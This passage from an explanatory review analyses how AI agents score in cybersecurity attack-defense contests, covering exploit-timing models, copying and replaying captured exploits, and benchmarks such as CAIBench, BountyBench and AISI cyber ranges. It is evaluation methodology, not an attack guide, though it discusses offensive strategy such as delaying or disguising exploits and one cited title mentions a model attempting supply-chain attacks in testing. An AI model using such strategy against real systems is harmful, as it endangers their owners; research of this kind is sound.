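In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) consider a single attacker that has an exploit and wants to use it when the most is at stake. They describe the exploit by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work then if the attacker waits.

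The attacker sets a threshold and uses the exploit only when the stakes reach it. If *a* is the chance that they do, and *G* is the average gain when they do, the exploit's value is

*V* = *aG* / [1 − *wP* + *aw*(*P* − *S*)].

The discount rate *w* is the value today of one point in the next period. In an example from the paper, *w* is 0.9 and a die roll sets the stakes at 1 to 6 points each year. Suppose persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. Using the exploit every year gives it a value of 5.47, and skipping the years with stakes of 1 or 2 raises that to 5.77. If stealth is also 0.8, using the exploit does not shorten its life, so the attacker should use it every year, for a value of 12.5.

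An attacker gains most from holding back an exploit when it would last if unused but not if used, and when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. When the stakes are constant, Axelrod and Iliev find that the attacker should use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

Attack-defense games are close to the constant case, since a flag is usually worth about as much in one round as in another. But stealth measures only whether the attacker keeps a working exploit, not what the attacker loses if the victim sends the exploit back, as player 1 does in the three-round example. That loss has to be subtracted from the gain, and it can make waiting the better choice even when the stakes never change.

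Like Axelrod and Iliev, Paulson and Griffin ask when to deploy a cyberweapon. Their alternative model, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, uses fewer quantities that are hard to measure.

### Contests that let a team patch in secret

In many attack-defense games, a team can secretly patch its own service before it attacks. Bao and colleagues leave this option out because they think secret patching is unlikely in the real world, where companies such as Microsoft publish their updates. In a contest, secret patching changes the best strategy considerably. If player 1 in the three-round example could patch in secret first, player 2 could not hit back, and player 1 would keep all 6 points.

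With more than two teams, a victim that copies the exploit can still use it on others. In the DEF CON 22 example, one team alone can take points from all 19 rivals and gains 361 points a round. If one victim copies the exploit without patching its own service, the team gains 181 points a round, so attacking is still worthwhile.

Holding the exploit back would not have extended the time the team had it to itself, because victims received their recordings three rounds late no matter when the attack began. A team that waited until the last three rounds would have kept rivals from scoring with the exploit, but it would have given up any points it could have earned after its first three rounds of attacking. Waiting makes more sense for a team that is already ahead and mainly wants to deny points to its rivals.

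In the Cyber Grand Challenge, rivals could see every patch, but a team could submit an exploit and a patch in the same round, which players in the model cannot do. The exploit first ran while the team's own service was down for patching. By the time a victim could send the exploit back, the patch was in place and, if it worked, blocked the attack. Victims could still use the exploit on other teams, which raised the victims' scores without reducing the first team's, because teams that broke into the same service did not share points.

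### Replaying the Cyber Grand Challenge on paper

Bao and colleagues used the contest's published scores to estimate how Shellphish would have done if their model had chosen its moves. They picked Shellphish because it had attacked and patched as soon as it could, so its record was a good indicator of its technical skill.

In one experiment on 11 services, researchers estimated the model's parameters from the first 80 rounds and applied the model to the remaining rounds. Shellphish's score on these services rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3 points, rising on five and falling on none.

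In the other, they estimated the parameters from the first 15 rounds and recalculated the score for the whole game:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Actual winner | 270,042 |
| Shellphish with the model's strategy | 268,543 |
| Actual second place | 262,036 |
| Shellphish's actual score | 254,452 |

Shellphish would have gained 14,091 points, or about 5.5%, and moved from third place to second. The difference in prize money was $250,000.

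Estimating the parameters from early rounds was sensible, because a team could have done the same during the contest. But the estimates and the test came from the same event, with the same opponents and similar programs, so the result may not carry over to another contest.

Bao and colleagues also kept the other teams' moves unchanged, though a real opponent might have reacted to a change in Shellphish's strategy. For example, if Shellphish had gone back to an unpatched program, a rival might have attacked a service it had left alone. The recorded scores cannot show whether that would have happened.

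The simulated Shellphish withdrew some patches after one round, once it had seen how much they reduced availability. If nobody was attacking a service, a patch that cut its availability by 10% lowered its score, so removing the patch was better. A team could follow that rule without considering replay. Bao and colleagues do not compare their model with such a simple rule or report how much of the gain came from withdrawing patches. Shellphish later calculated that more selective patching would have won it the contest, which suggests that patching policy alone could have produced a gain this large.

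They also had to simplify the model to fit the contest. They treated Shellphish's six rivals as one player, so the calculation could not represent one rival using a captured exploit against another. Because the scoring was not zero-sum, they looked for an equilibrium in the current round only. A victim can replay an exploit only in later rounds, so the calculation seems to leave out most of the harm from replay. The higher score is some evidence that Shellphish patched too readily, but very little evidence about when a team should hold back an exploit because rivals might copy it.

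### Estimating an opponent's skill

A team using the model would need to estimate its rivals' parameters, and rivals can distort those estimates. Bao and colleagues give the example of a player that never attacks so that it appears bad at writing exploits.

A player can also learn from not being attacked. Suppose player 1 captures every attack, and player 2 always attacks as soon as it can. If player 1 has seen no attacks, player 2 does not have an exploit. The model does not account for this, and its estimate of the probability that player 2 knows the flaw rises every round. A team that relied on the model might patch too early because it feared a rival that had found nothing.

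The model also treats each flaw separately and assumes that players have enough resources for every task. A team with several flaws to handle and few people might have to choose between finishing an exploit and writing a patch. Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024) study this problem for capture-the-flag games in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*. Each player has a limited budget and tries to guess how the other will spend theirs. If both keep adjusting to the other's expected plan, their choices eventually repeat in a cycle.

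### Later models

Later models mostly address questions other than copying. *The Cyber Alliance Game* (Benkő and Biczók, 2024) extends the cyber-hawk game by rewarding a country for sharing a flaw with its allies. Mutual sharing is an equilibrium if country 1's reward is at least *p* and country 2's is at least 1 − *p*. For equally skilled countries, each reward must therefore be worth at least half as much as a successful attack. As in the original game, a victim cannot reuse the exploit.

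In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues study whether a government should report a flaw or keep it for attacks. According to Benkő and Biczók's summary, reporting is much better when the flaw affects the country's own systems. *CyGym* (2025) is a framework for simulating attacks on computer networks. The attacker may have an exploit the defender does not know about, and the defender has to plan using only the probabilities of the exploits it might face.

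The closest follow-up is *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (Bao, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on contests between automated systems. It considers strategy among multiple players and draws on systems from the Cyber Grand Challenge, including Mechanical Phish. A model of a full attack-defense game would also need to include secret patches and let a victim use a captured exploit against teams other than the one that sent it.

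## What an AI agent's score in such a game measures

An AI agent can score high because it found a flaw before anyone else, because it copied a rival's exploit, or because it kept its services running while other teams stole each other's flags. A researcher who wants to use the score as a measure of skill has to separate these cases.

### The parts of a score

Under rules like those of DEF CON 22, an agent's score changes over the game by

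points from exploits it found + points from exploits it took − losses to teams that found the flaw themselves − losses to teams that copied an exploit − losses from downtime.

(Teams also got a small income from other teams' downtime.) Each part depends on the opponents, and most also depend on the visibility rules:

| Part | What it depends on besides the agent |
|---|---|
| Exploits it found | How many rivals still have the flaw, and how many other teams rob the same victims |
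| Exploits it took | Whether anyone attacks it with something worth copying, and whether it can see the traffic |
| Losses to finders | How good the rivals are, and whether they choose to attack this agent |
| Losses to copiers | Whether other victims can see the attack, and how fast they adapt it |
| Downtime | How strict the organisers' checks are, and whether rivals' patches are available to copy |

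Even with full records, it is hard to separate the points a team lost to finders, who discovered an exploit themselves, from those it lost to copiers, who reused one. At DEF CON 22, a team whose flag was stolen in a round lost 19 points however many teams stole it, so a copier added nothing to the loss if a finder had also succeeded. A fair count would attribute losses to copiers only in rounds when no finder succeeded. The Cyber Grand Challenge raises the same problem, because only the first intruder in a round lowered a service's security number.

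A team that runs a rival's patch loses fewer points to attackers but gains none for the patch. Its score looks the same as if it had fixed the flaw itself.

### What one copier does to two scores

In the DEF CON 22 example, an agent that has patched its own service and is the only one exploiting all 19 rivals gains 361 points a round. If one rival copies the exploit but leaves its own service unpatched, the first agent gains only 181 points a round, 9 from each of the other 18 rivals and 19 from the copier. The copier gains 162 points and loses 19.

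The finder now earns half as many points, though neither team has become better or worse at finding flaws. If the copier also uses the recording to patch its own service, both teams earn 162 points a round, and no one can tell from their scores which of them found the flaw.

More copiers reduce the finder's income further:

| Copiers | Finder's points per round if copiers leave their services open | If copiers patch |
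|---|---|---|
| 0 | 361 | 361 |
| 1 | 181 | 162 |
| 2 | 120 | 102 |
| 4 | 61 | 45 |
| 8 | 38 | 22 |

Eight copiers is a realistic number, since eight teams first scored on the DEF CON 22 web server in the same round.

The visibility rules decide how long the finder has the exploit to itself, which at DEF CON 22 was three rounds, or 1,083 points. Suppose the attack continues for 21 rounds, by which time the victims' pools for that service are almost empty, and one rival copies the exploit as soon as it gets a recording. The copier never patches:

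| When victims get the recording | Rounds the finder has alone | Finder's points | Copier's points, before its own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21 | 7,581 | 0 |
| After three rounds | 3 | 4,341 | 2,916 |
| By the next round | 1 | 3,981 | 3,240 |

The finder did the same work in all three cases, but it scored almost twice as much when nobody could see its traffic. Its score depends just as much on whether a rival can copy its work. Against 19 teams that never read their traffic recordings, it would earn 7,581 points under any of these rules.

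The example leaves out victims that patch without copying, which would cut the income of both teams.

### Shellphish and the team that did nothing

Staying online can count for more than hacking skill. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, stole the most flags (402) from the most services (15), and rivals broke into fewer of its services (12) than of any other team's, but it came third. The winner, Mayhem, stole 187 flags and was offline for most of the second half.

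Team Shellphish later calculated what it would have scored with other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (its actual strategy) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

A team that connected to the game and then did nothing would have scored slightly more than Mechanical Phish, one of the best attackers. Downtime explains much of this. Mechanical Phish submitted 107 patched programs, and Team Shellphish estimates that the system lost about 17,000 points in the rounds of downtime that followed these submissions.

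These figures depend on assumptions about the rivals. For the strategy of never patching, Team Shellphish assumed that once anyone used an exploit against any team, the exploit would also hit Shellphish in that round and every later round while the service stayed in play. Read literally, this harsh assumption includes Shellphish's own exploits, as if a rival had captured each one immediately and sent it back.

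The calculation otherwise assumes that rivals would have behaved the same way. A team with an exploit might not have launched it because it saw that all its opponents had patched, but would have launched it against an unpatched Shellphish. Team Shellphish mentions this possibility but thinks it happened rarely, because ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, patched only 10 programs. The calculation could also err in the other direction, because rivals could download Mechanical Phish's patches and might have found fewer flaws without them.

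Third place for an idle team is especially doubtful because the calculation uses the scores its rivals actually got. Shellphish's victims would have scored more if it had not attacked them. The scoreboard counted availability out of 100, so a fully available service lost at least 100 points in any round when someone broke into it. DeepRed, in fourth place, finished 3,919 points below the idle team's total. Intruders got into its services 87 times, counting each service once per round. If Shellphish was the only intruder in about 40 of those cases, DeepRed would have finished ahead of the idle team.

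Patching right after attacking, the strategy that would have won, was a response to exploit capture. Team Shellphish had considered it, assuming victims could quickly steal an exploit, but chose to patch almost everything instead because it expected rivals to break into about 70% of the services.

A bug in Mechanical Phish also makes it clearer where some of its exploits came from. The system was supposed to analyze its recorded traffic throughout the game but did so only for the first 15 rounds, so it cannot have captured exploits for services the organisers introduced later. Its points from those services are close to what an agent would score if it could not see any traffic.

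Measurement error affected the scores too. In a service's first round no team could have patched it, so availability should have been the same for everyone. But it averaged 99.85% for the team CSDS and 98.24% for Shellphish. That 1.6 percentage point gap is larger than the 1.1% difference in total score between third and fourth place.

### An agent playing against itself

In all 23 matches reported in *Cybersecurity AI*, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, both teams ran the same software, CAI, with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. CAI comes from Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers.

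The matches took place on Hack The Box. Each team's attacking agent received only the address of the opponent's machine. A team could earn up to 300 points for stealing flags and 200 for keeping its services available.

The researchers counted how many of the 46 teams (two in each match) succeeded at each task:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
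| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept full availability and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

More teams patched a flaw than broke in, a statistically significant difference. Balassone and colleagues find no significant difference when defenders must also keep their services available. They conclude that attack and defense are about equally hard for these agents, but 46 teams are too few to show that. The 95% interval for the difference between the rates of breaking in and patching with full availability runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

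The strictest definition of defense also depends on the opponent, because a team counts as having kept intruders out even if the opposing agent never found a flaw to exploit.

Flags rarely decided who won. Twelve matches were draws. In 10 of the other 11, both teams earned equal points for flags, so availability alone decided the result. In the remaining match, on the Jayne machine, Team 1 stole both flags and won by 350 to 100.

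As with Shellphish, patching could lower a team's score. In the second match on the Juggler machine, Team 1 found and patched a flaw but lost 29 availability points. Team 2 won 200 to 171 without finding or patching anything.

Very different play could also produce the same score. Nine matches ended 200–200 without a stolen flag. In three of them both teams had patched a flaw, while in five neither team had detected one.

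Both teams ran the same agent, so a gap between their scores can't mean that one agent is better. The median winning margin in the decided matches was 40 points. Four machines were used twice, and the result changed on three of them. On the Circus machine, Team 1 won the first match by 200 to 142 and lost the second by 171 to 200. Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decided matches, which could be due to chance or to some difference in how the researchers ran the two sides. People also had to steer the agents towards other methods at times, so the agents' successes were partly due to human help.

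### One agent against several opponents

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, also comes from Alias Robotics, and it compares the company's own products with those of others. In one experiment, the company's language model, alias1, played 20-minute matches against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent per machine. The two shared their context, so each could use what the other had seen and done.

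| Opponent of alias1 | Machines won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

All three models ran inside CAI, the company's own framework, which may suit alias1 better than the others.

In another experiment, CAI with alias1 played against four coding tools from other companies. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, which looked after two easy machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, at the same time. The researchers report the share of the points that each opponent won, and the rest went to CAI:

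| Opponent | Opponent's share | CAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Codex | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen Code | 13.6% | 86.4% |

CAI's share ranged from 57% to 86% on the same machines under the same rules. Some of that variation may be due to chance, but much of it probably reflects how strong the opponents were. The reported average, 69.6%, would have been different with another set of opponents.

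*CAIBench* also claims that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. That figure compares CAI's best results from four matches with each opponent's results from its only match, so CAI had more chances at a high score. The win rates for this experiment also contain an error, since one agent's record of 20% won, 50% tied and 30% lost is impossible over two machines.

A service that passed all its checks for 20 minutes earned 20 × 13 = 260 points, so a team could get 520 points from the two machines without finding, fixing or stealing anything. CAI's best total was 751, which puts the next best agent below 290, less than an idle team could get. Perhaps the other agents damaged their own services. Some matches may also have ended early, because a team that captured all the enemy's root flags (the more valuable kind) won immediately and the availability points stopped.

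### What these agents could see

Neither paper describes organisers publishing patches or giving the agents recordings of traffic. But the defending agents controlled their own machines, so they could look at attacks in the logs.

*Cybersecurity AI* describes a match on the Opera machine in which Team 1's defending agent, after fixing several flaws, examined the requests reaching its web server. It listed the pages Team 2 was attacking and the commands Team 2 was trying to run. It concluded from the server's replies that its patches were working.

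An agent with this information could try to send the same attack back. Team 1's attacking agent did exploit one of these flaws on Team 2's machine, but Balassone and colleagues credit it with discovering the flaw itself. The published log entries don't show whether it did, because they all have the same clock time. If both agents shared one step count, the attacking agent was already reading Team 2's files eight steps before the defending agent described Team 2's attacks. The defending agent had found the same flaw in its own code about 50 steps before that, so the attacking agent might also have got the idea from its teammate.

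In *CAIBench*, a team's two agents shared their context, which made capture easier because the attacking agent could immediately use anything the defending agent read in a log. But the defending agent was not allowed to install new tools, so it could record traffic only if the machine already had a program for it. Agents could also check the state of their services on a status page. The page apparently listed both teams, so an agent may have been able to notice when a rival's service went down, perhaps for patching.

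Each team's patches stayed on its own machines. An agent that broke into an opponent's machine could have compared the files there with its own team's copies to see what the opponent had changed. Neither paper reports an agent doing this or replaying an opponent's exploit.

Agents had little reason to copy because there was no third team to attack. A stolen flag added to the thief's score without lowering the victim's. Of the five parts, availability makes up most of these scores, and some points come from exploits that the agents probably found themselves. The scores do not measure how well an agent would copy others or how much it would lose to copiers.

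The models are also from 2025, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Later matches and other contests

*A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*, a January 2026 paper in the same series, comes closest to testing whether agents benefit from sharing information within a team. One team's agents shared a context and a single attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take. Against a baseline team, they won 38.1% of their matches and lost 33.3% on Cowsay, and won 52.4% and lost 28.6% on Pingpong.

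The percentages would fit 21 matches on each machine. The Cowsay result would then be eight wins and seven losses, which is no real evidence of an advantage. The Pingpong result would be stronger, at eleven wins and six losses, but chance could still explain it. The win rates also don't show whether the attacking agent ever used something its partner had seen in an opponent's attack.

Other contests with AI entrants provide even less evidence about copying. The Korea Times (2026) describes an "AI Hacker" that looked for flaws and fixed them alongside human experts at Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, but gives neither the AI's score nor the contest's rules on traffic. qweary, who took part in a college defense contest in March 2026, describes a team there made up entirely of AI agents. A separate group of attackers did all the hacking, so the agents had no rival teams to attack with a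 captured exploit.

Nobody seems to have published a logged case of an AI agent replaying a captured exploit or copying a patch in an attack-defense game. It may well have happened, because teams at the 2026 DEF CON final could use AI without restriction, and players at that contest had replayed exploits the year before.

### What a report on an agent should include

A report on an agent's score should state the origin of each exploit and patch that earned or saved points. The origin of a solution matters in simpler tests too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a comparison of published puzzles and live competitions in which researchers found 71 cases where a model had apparently remembered the solution. Removing these cases lowered the agents' average success rate by 29 percentage points. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces the origin of such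 successes using records of an agent's steps.

In an attack-defense game, the record would need to show whether the agent had opened a recording or a rival's patch before it wrote its own version. An agent may learn only the location of a flaw from an opponent and work out the exploit alone, or it may see an attack on a flaw it was already studying. The report should count these cases separately from "found" and "copied".

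The report should also say when each exploit and patch was first used and when the agent could first have seen a rival's version of it. These times must come from a clock that all the machines share, unlike those in the published Opera log.

An agent's score depends as much on its opponents as on the agent itself, so a report of the score should include the opponents' models, software and budgets, and how often each one attacked. Anthropic, which develops Claude, entered it in a qualifying round for a college defense contest in February 2025, where it finished 10th of 28 teams. Anthropic says the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, so the result is weaker evidence of defensive skill than the ranking alone suggests.

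*CyberDual* (2026), a test in which AI agents submit harmful changes to software and AI reviewers try to catch them, includes a plan, not yet carried out, for comparing agents more fairly. Every reviewer would face every valid attack, and researchers would score attackers and reviewers separately and publish the counts, the excluded cases and a confidence interval for each pair. For an attack-defense game, a similar table of results would show whether an agent does well against everyone or only against weak opponents, although a game of twenty teams has far too many possible line-ups to test them all.

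The report should also describe which traffic and patches each agent could see, after what delay, and whether a team's attacking and defending agents shared what they learned. If agents control their own machines, the report should include whether they could record traffic themselves.

Repeat matches show how much of a score is luck. In the 23 matches of *Cybersecurity AI*, the score difference between the two identical teams had a standard deviation of about 62 points, so researchers would need around 20 matches to reliably detect a true difference of 40 points between two agents. The recorded model fees for all 23 matches came to $194, less than $9 a match.

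Researchers should withhold the recordings from only the tested agent in some of the repeat matches, to measure what it gains by copying, and from only its rivals in others, to measure what it loses to copiers. In the 21-round example, hiding the recordings from everyone raises the finder's score from 4,341 to 7,581 points and lowers the points the copier takes from 2,916 to zero. Hiding them only from the finder changes nothing, because it never copied anything.

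The score difference between matches with and without traffic recordings includes more than the copied points, because players may change their strategy when they know that nobody can see their attacks. An agent without recordings also loses information it needs to patch its own services. These effects are hard to separate with human teams, because a player who reads the traffic to write a patch will remember the exploit. With AI agents, researchers can show the recordings to the defending agent and keep them from the attacking one. CAI already has a setting that stops a team's agents from sharing context.

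## Why separate tests of offense and defense miss these effects

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* points out that existing benchmarks of AI agents' hacking skills mostly assess attack and defense separately. In these tests, the agent either attacks without a live defender or defends without a live attacker, so it has no rival to copy from. A researcher might run one test of each kind and use the two scores to predict how the agent would do in an attack-defense game.

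The argument against doing this has four steps:

1. A one-sided test leaves out the opponent or replaces it with something that cannot respond, such as an unattended network or a ready-made exploit.
2. An agent can copy only what an opponent has revealed, by attacking or by patching.
3. The points an agent gains or loses through copying therefore depend on whom it plays, and nobody can calculate them from one score for attack and one for defense.
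4. These points can decide who wins.

### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose two agents, X and Y, play a game with ten services. X can exploit and patch services 1 to 6, and Y can exploit and patch services 5 to 10. In separate tests, each agent scores 6 out of 10 on both attack and defense.

They then play each other for 20 rounds, with one point for each stolen flag. Both patch what they can before the first round. Y has patched services 5 and 6, so X steals flags only from services 1 to 4. Y steals only from services 7 to 10. Each takes four flags a round, and they tie 80–80.

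Now suppose X can also patch a service after seeing a recorded attack on it. Y breaks into services 7 to 10 in the first round, and X patches all four before the second. Y gets no more flags, so X wins 80–4. Both agents' scores on the separate tests stay the same, because nobody attacks X during the attack test, and in the defense test X has to find the flaws without a recording.

| Who patches from captured traffic after one round | X's points | Y's points |
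|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| X | 80 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 80 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The separate scores are the same in all four rows, so no formula using only those scores can predict the result. A researcher who also knew which services each agent solved could work out the 80–80 tie, but still would not know whether X can patch from a recording.

The visibility rules also affect the score. If recordings arrive *d* rounds late and X patches as soon as it has them, Y scores 4*d* points. With the three-round delay of DEF CON 22, X would win 80–12.

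X cannot replay the exploits it captured from Y here, because Y has already patched those services. Now suppose a third team, Z, joins the game and finds, patches and copies nothing, and every team that steals a flag gets a full point for it. Without copying, X and Y finish with 200 points each, 80 from each other and 120 from Z. If X patches after one round and also replays Y's four exploits against Z for the remaining 19 rounds, it beats Y by 276 to 124, which is twice its lead in the game without Z.

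Copying looks powerful with these numbers because X always succeeds within a round and Y knows four flaws that X does not. The example shows that copying can change the winner, but not that it often does. *CAIBench* reports about 70% success on tests of security knowledge and only 20–40% in attack-defense scenarios. This gap isn't evidence about copying, because answering questions differs from breaking into a machine in many other ways.

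### Networks with nobody on guard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far AI models can get into them. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

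A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. By July, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could complete nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

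AISI warns that its ranges lack active defenders and that models are not penalized for triggering security alerts. A model can therefore repeat a conspicuous attack any number of times. In an attack-defense game, each repetition would give the victim another copy of the exploit.

AISI announced results on 1 December 2026 from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. To succeed, a model had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

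Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI agent responded to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

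GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. If recordings had arrived 15 minutes late, as at DEF CON 22, a live defender would have had more than 15 hours to study the attack while it was still under way. The models also devised new techniques and built their own tools during the attack, and a victim could have learned from any of this that crossed the network.

Adding a live defender to a range would test whether the defender can use a recording of an attack to patch, but not whether it can replay the exploit, because the attacker has no services of its own and there is no third team to attack. Testing replay requires an opponent that both attacks and defends, as in an attack-defense game.

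The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on offense alone. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. If the evasion score reflects how easily a victim would notice an attack, the newer model has more exploits for opponents to capture but is barely better at hiding them.

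### Contests between teams that never meet

Hack The Box, the training site that hosted the agent matches in *Cybersecurity AI*, also runs contests in which teams solve challenges set by the organisers. In April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, on a par with 403 human teams, but did much worse than humans on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

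A larger contest, NeuroGrid, took place that November. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 human-supervised teams of AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The teams had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

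In the company's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The agents' accounts earned 4.6% of all points. It is hard to tell from this how much the agents helped, because strong teams were more likely to use them.

None of these accounts mentions a live opponent whose work a team could have copied.

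A newer test, *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), makes agents choose their targets, as players in an attack-defense game must. It put 40 flawed web services on one machine and did not tell the agents which flaws they contained. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro, submitted 11 correct flags. But nobody defended the services, so an agent could leave a difficult one for later with no risk that someone would patch it.

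### Attack and defense on the same software

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. The systems' owners had paid between $10 and $30,485 for a report of each flaw. There were three tasks:

- **Detect:** find a flaw without being told where it is, and write an exploit for it.
- **Exploit:** write an exploit for a flaw that the researchers describe.
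- **Patch:** repair a flaw that the researchers describe.

One flaw, in a platform called Lunary, let a user delete another user's project. A successful patch made the program check that the project belonged to the user's own organisation. The researchers scored a patch by running the patched program and trying their own exploit on it. The patch passed if the exploit failed and the program's normal functions still worked.

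The Patch task therefore tested a patch against a single exploit that never changed. A live attacker might find a way around the patch, as Dragon Sector did with the mail server at DEF CON 22. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing a patch against more exploits would give more confidence in it.

With up to three attempts per task, the agents' success rates were:

| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
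|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents built by the researchers | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three coding tools (the first three rows) are better at defense than at offense. But in the defense test, the agents were told which flaw to repair. In the Detect task, where they had to find a flaw themselves, the best agent, Codex CLI with o3-high, succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

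A player in an attack-defense game starts without a description of the flaw, and an opponent's attack can supply some of that information. The gap between 12.5% and 90% suggests that this information could be very valuable. But the gap doesn't measure the value of capturing an exploit, because Detect also requires an exploit and a recording of an attack is harder to use than a written description.

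The researchers also gave some agents increasingly detailed hints and found that performance improved with more information. The researchers decide how much an agent learns in the benchmark, whereas its opponents' actions partly determine this in a game.

The models in BountyBench are from 2025, and newer ones do well on a similar test. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which covers finding and patching security bugs, ranked a model called Wonder first with 80.36%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 77.98%. The leaderboard gives only one accuracy figure per model, so readers cannot compare a model's attack and defense.

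Like the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge had automated systems find and patch flaws in software. Unlike the 2016 systems, they did not attack each other.

### Testing copying on its own

Researchers could add a separate test of copying. They could give an agent an unpatched service and a recording of a successful attack on it, then measure how long the agent takes to write a patch and an exploit that works on other copies of the service. To test what the agent learns from patches, they could give it the original and patched versions of a program.

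Parts of such a test already exist. The ShellSwap experiment measured how often a program could adapt a captured exploit that researchers had already isolated. Simbian Research Lab, part of a security vendor, tests how well models find traces of attacks in recorded system data. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average, according to Security Today (2026). Players in an attack-defense game have an easier search because they can look for their own flags.

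ExploitBench comes close to testing patch-based exploit generation. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model receives known flaws, their patches, and both the vulnerable and the repaired programs. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI is concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test material during training. If it remembered published exploits, the score does not show that it can build them from patches.

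A separate test of copying would fill an important gap in the ten-service example. Suppose X has a chance *c* of turning each recording into a patch before the next round, and that if it fails once it never succeeds. Y's expected score is then

80 − 76*c*.

The test would give the researcher an estimate of *c*. But the 76 depends on Y, which attacks from the first round with four exploits that X lacks, leaving 19 rounds in which a patch saves points. If Y never attacked, X would have nothing to copy, however good it was at copying.

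Y can also lower *c* by disguising its exploits, so a success rate measured on recordings of undisguised exploits may be too high. In the three-team version, if each team sees only its own traffic, Y can attack Z from the start but wait until the last round to attack X. Y still gets its four flags from X, and X has no time to replay the exploits against Z. Y again finishes with 124 points, but X gets 200 instead of 276. A separate test of copying cannot show whether Y would think of delaying its attack on X.

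Agents can also benefit from each other's work in tests that weren't designed to study copying. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress an earlier, different model had made. If researchers don't reset the target between runs, a model's score may include another model's work. RAND also recommends testing agents against active defenders.

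### Using recorded opponents

Researchers could record an opponent's attacks and patches over a whole game, including when it revealed each exploit, and play them back to every agent they test. All the agents would face the same opponent, and the researchers would pay to run only one agent per match. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. If two live agents each spent that much, 20 matches would cost $6,720, compared with $3,360 against a recorded opponent.

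An attacker replayed from a recording cannot change its exploit when the defender blocks it, so a keyword filter like the one PPP got past at DEF CON 22 would stop the attack for the rest of the match and look as good as a real patch.

A recorded opponent also cannot copy anything from the agent under test, so the agent can send its best exploit openly in every round without losing points for it. Both problems make the score overestimate how well the agent would do against a live opponent.

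Recorded opponents may still be good enough for comparing many agents cheaply. The most promising agents could then play live opponents that always use the same model and settings. These opponents react to the agent's actions, but results will vary from match to match.

### If strong agents find the same flaws

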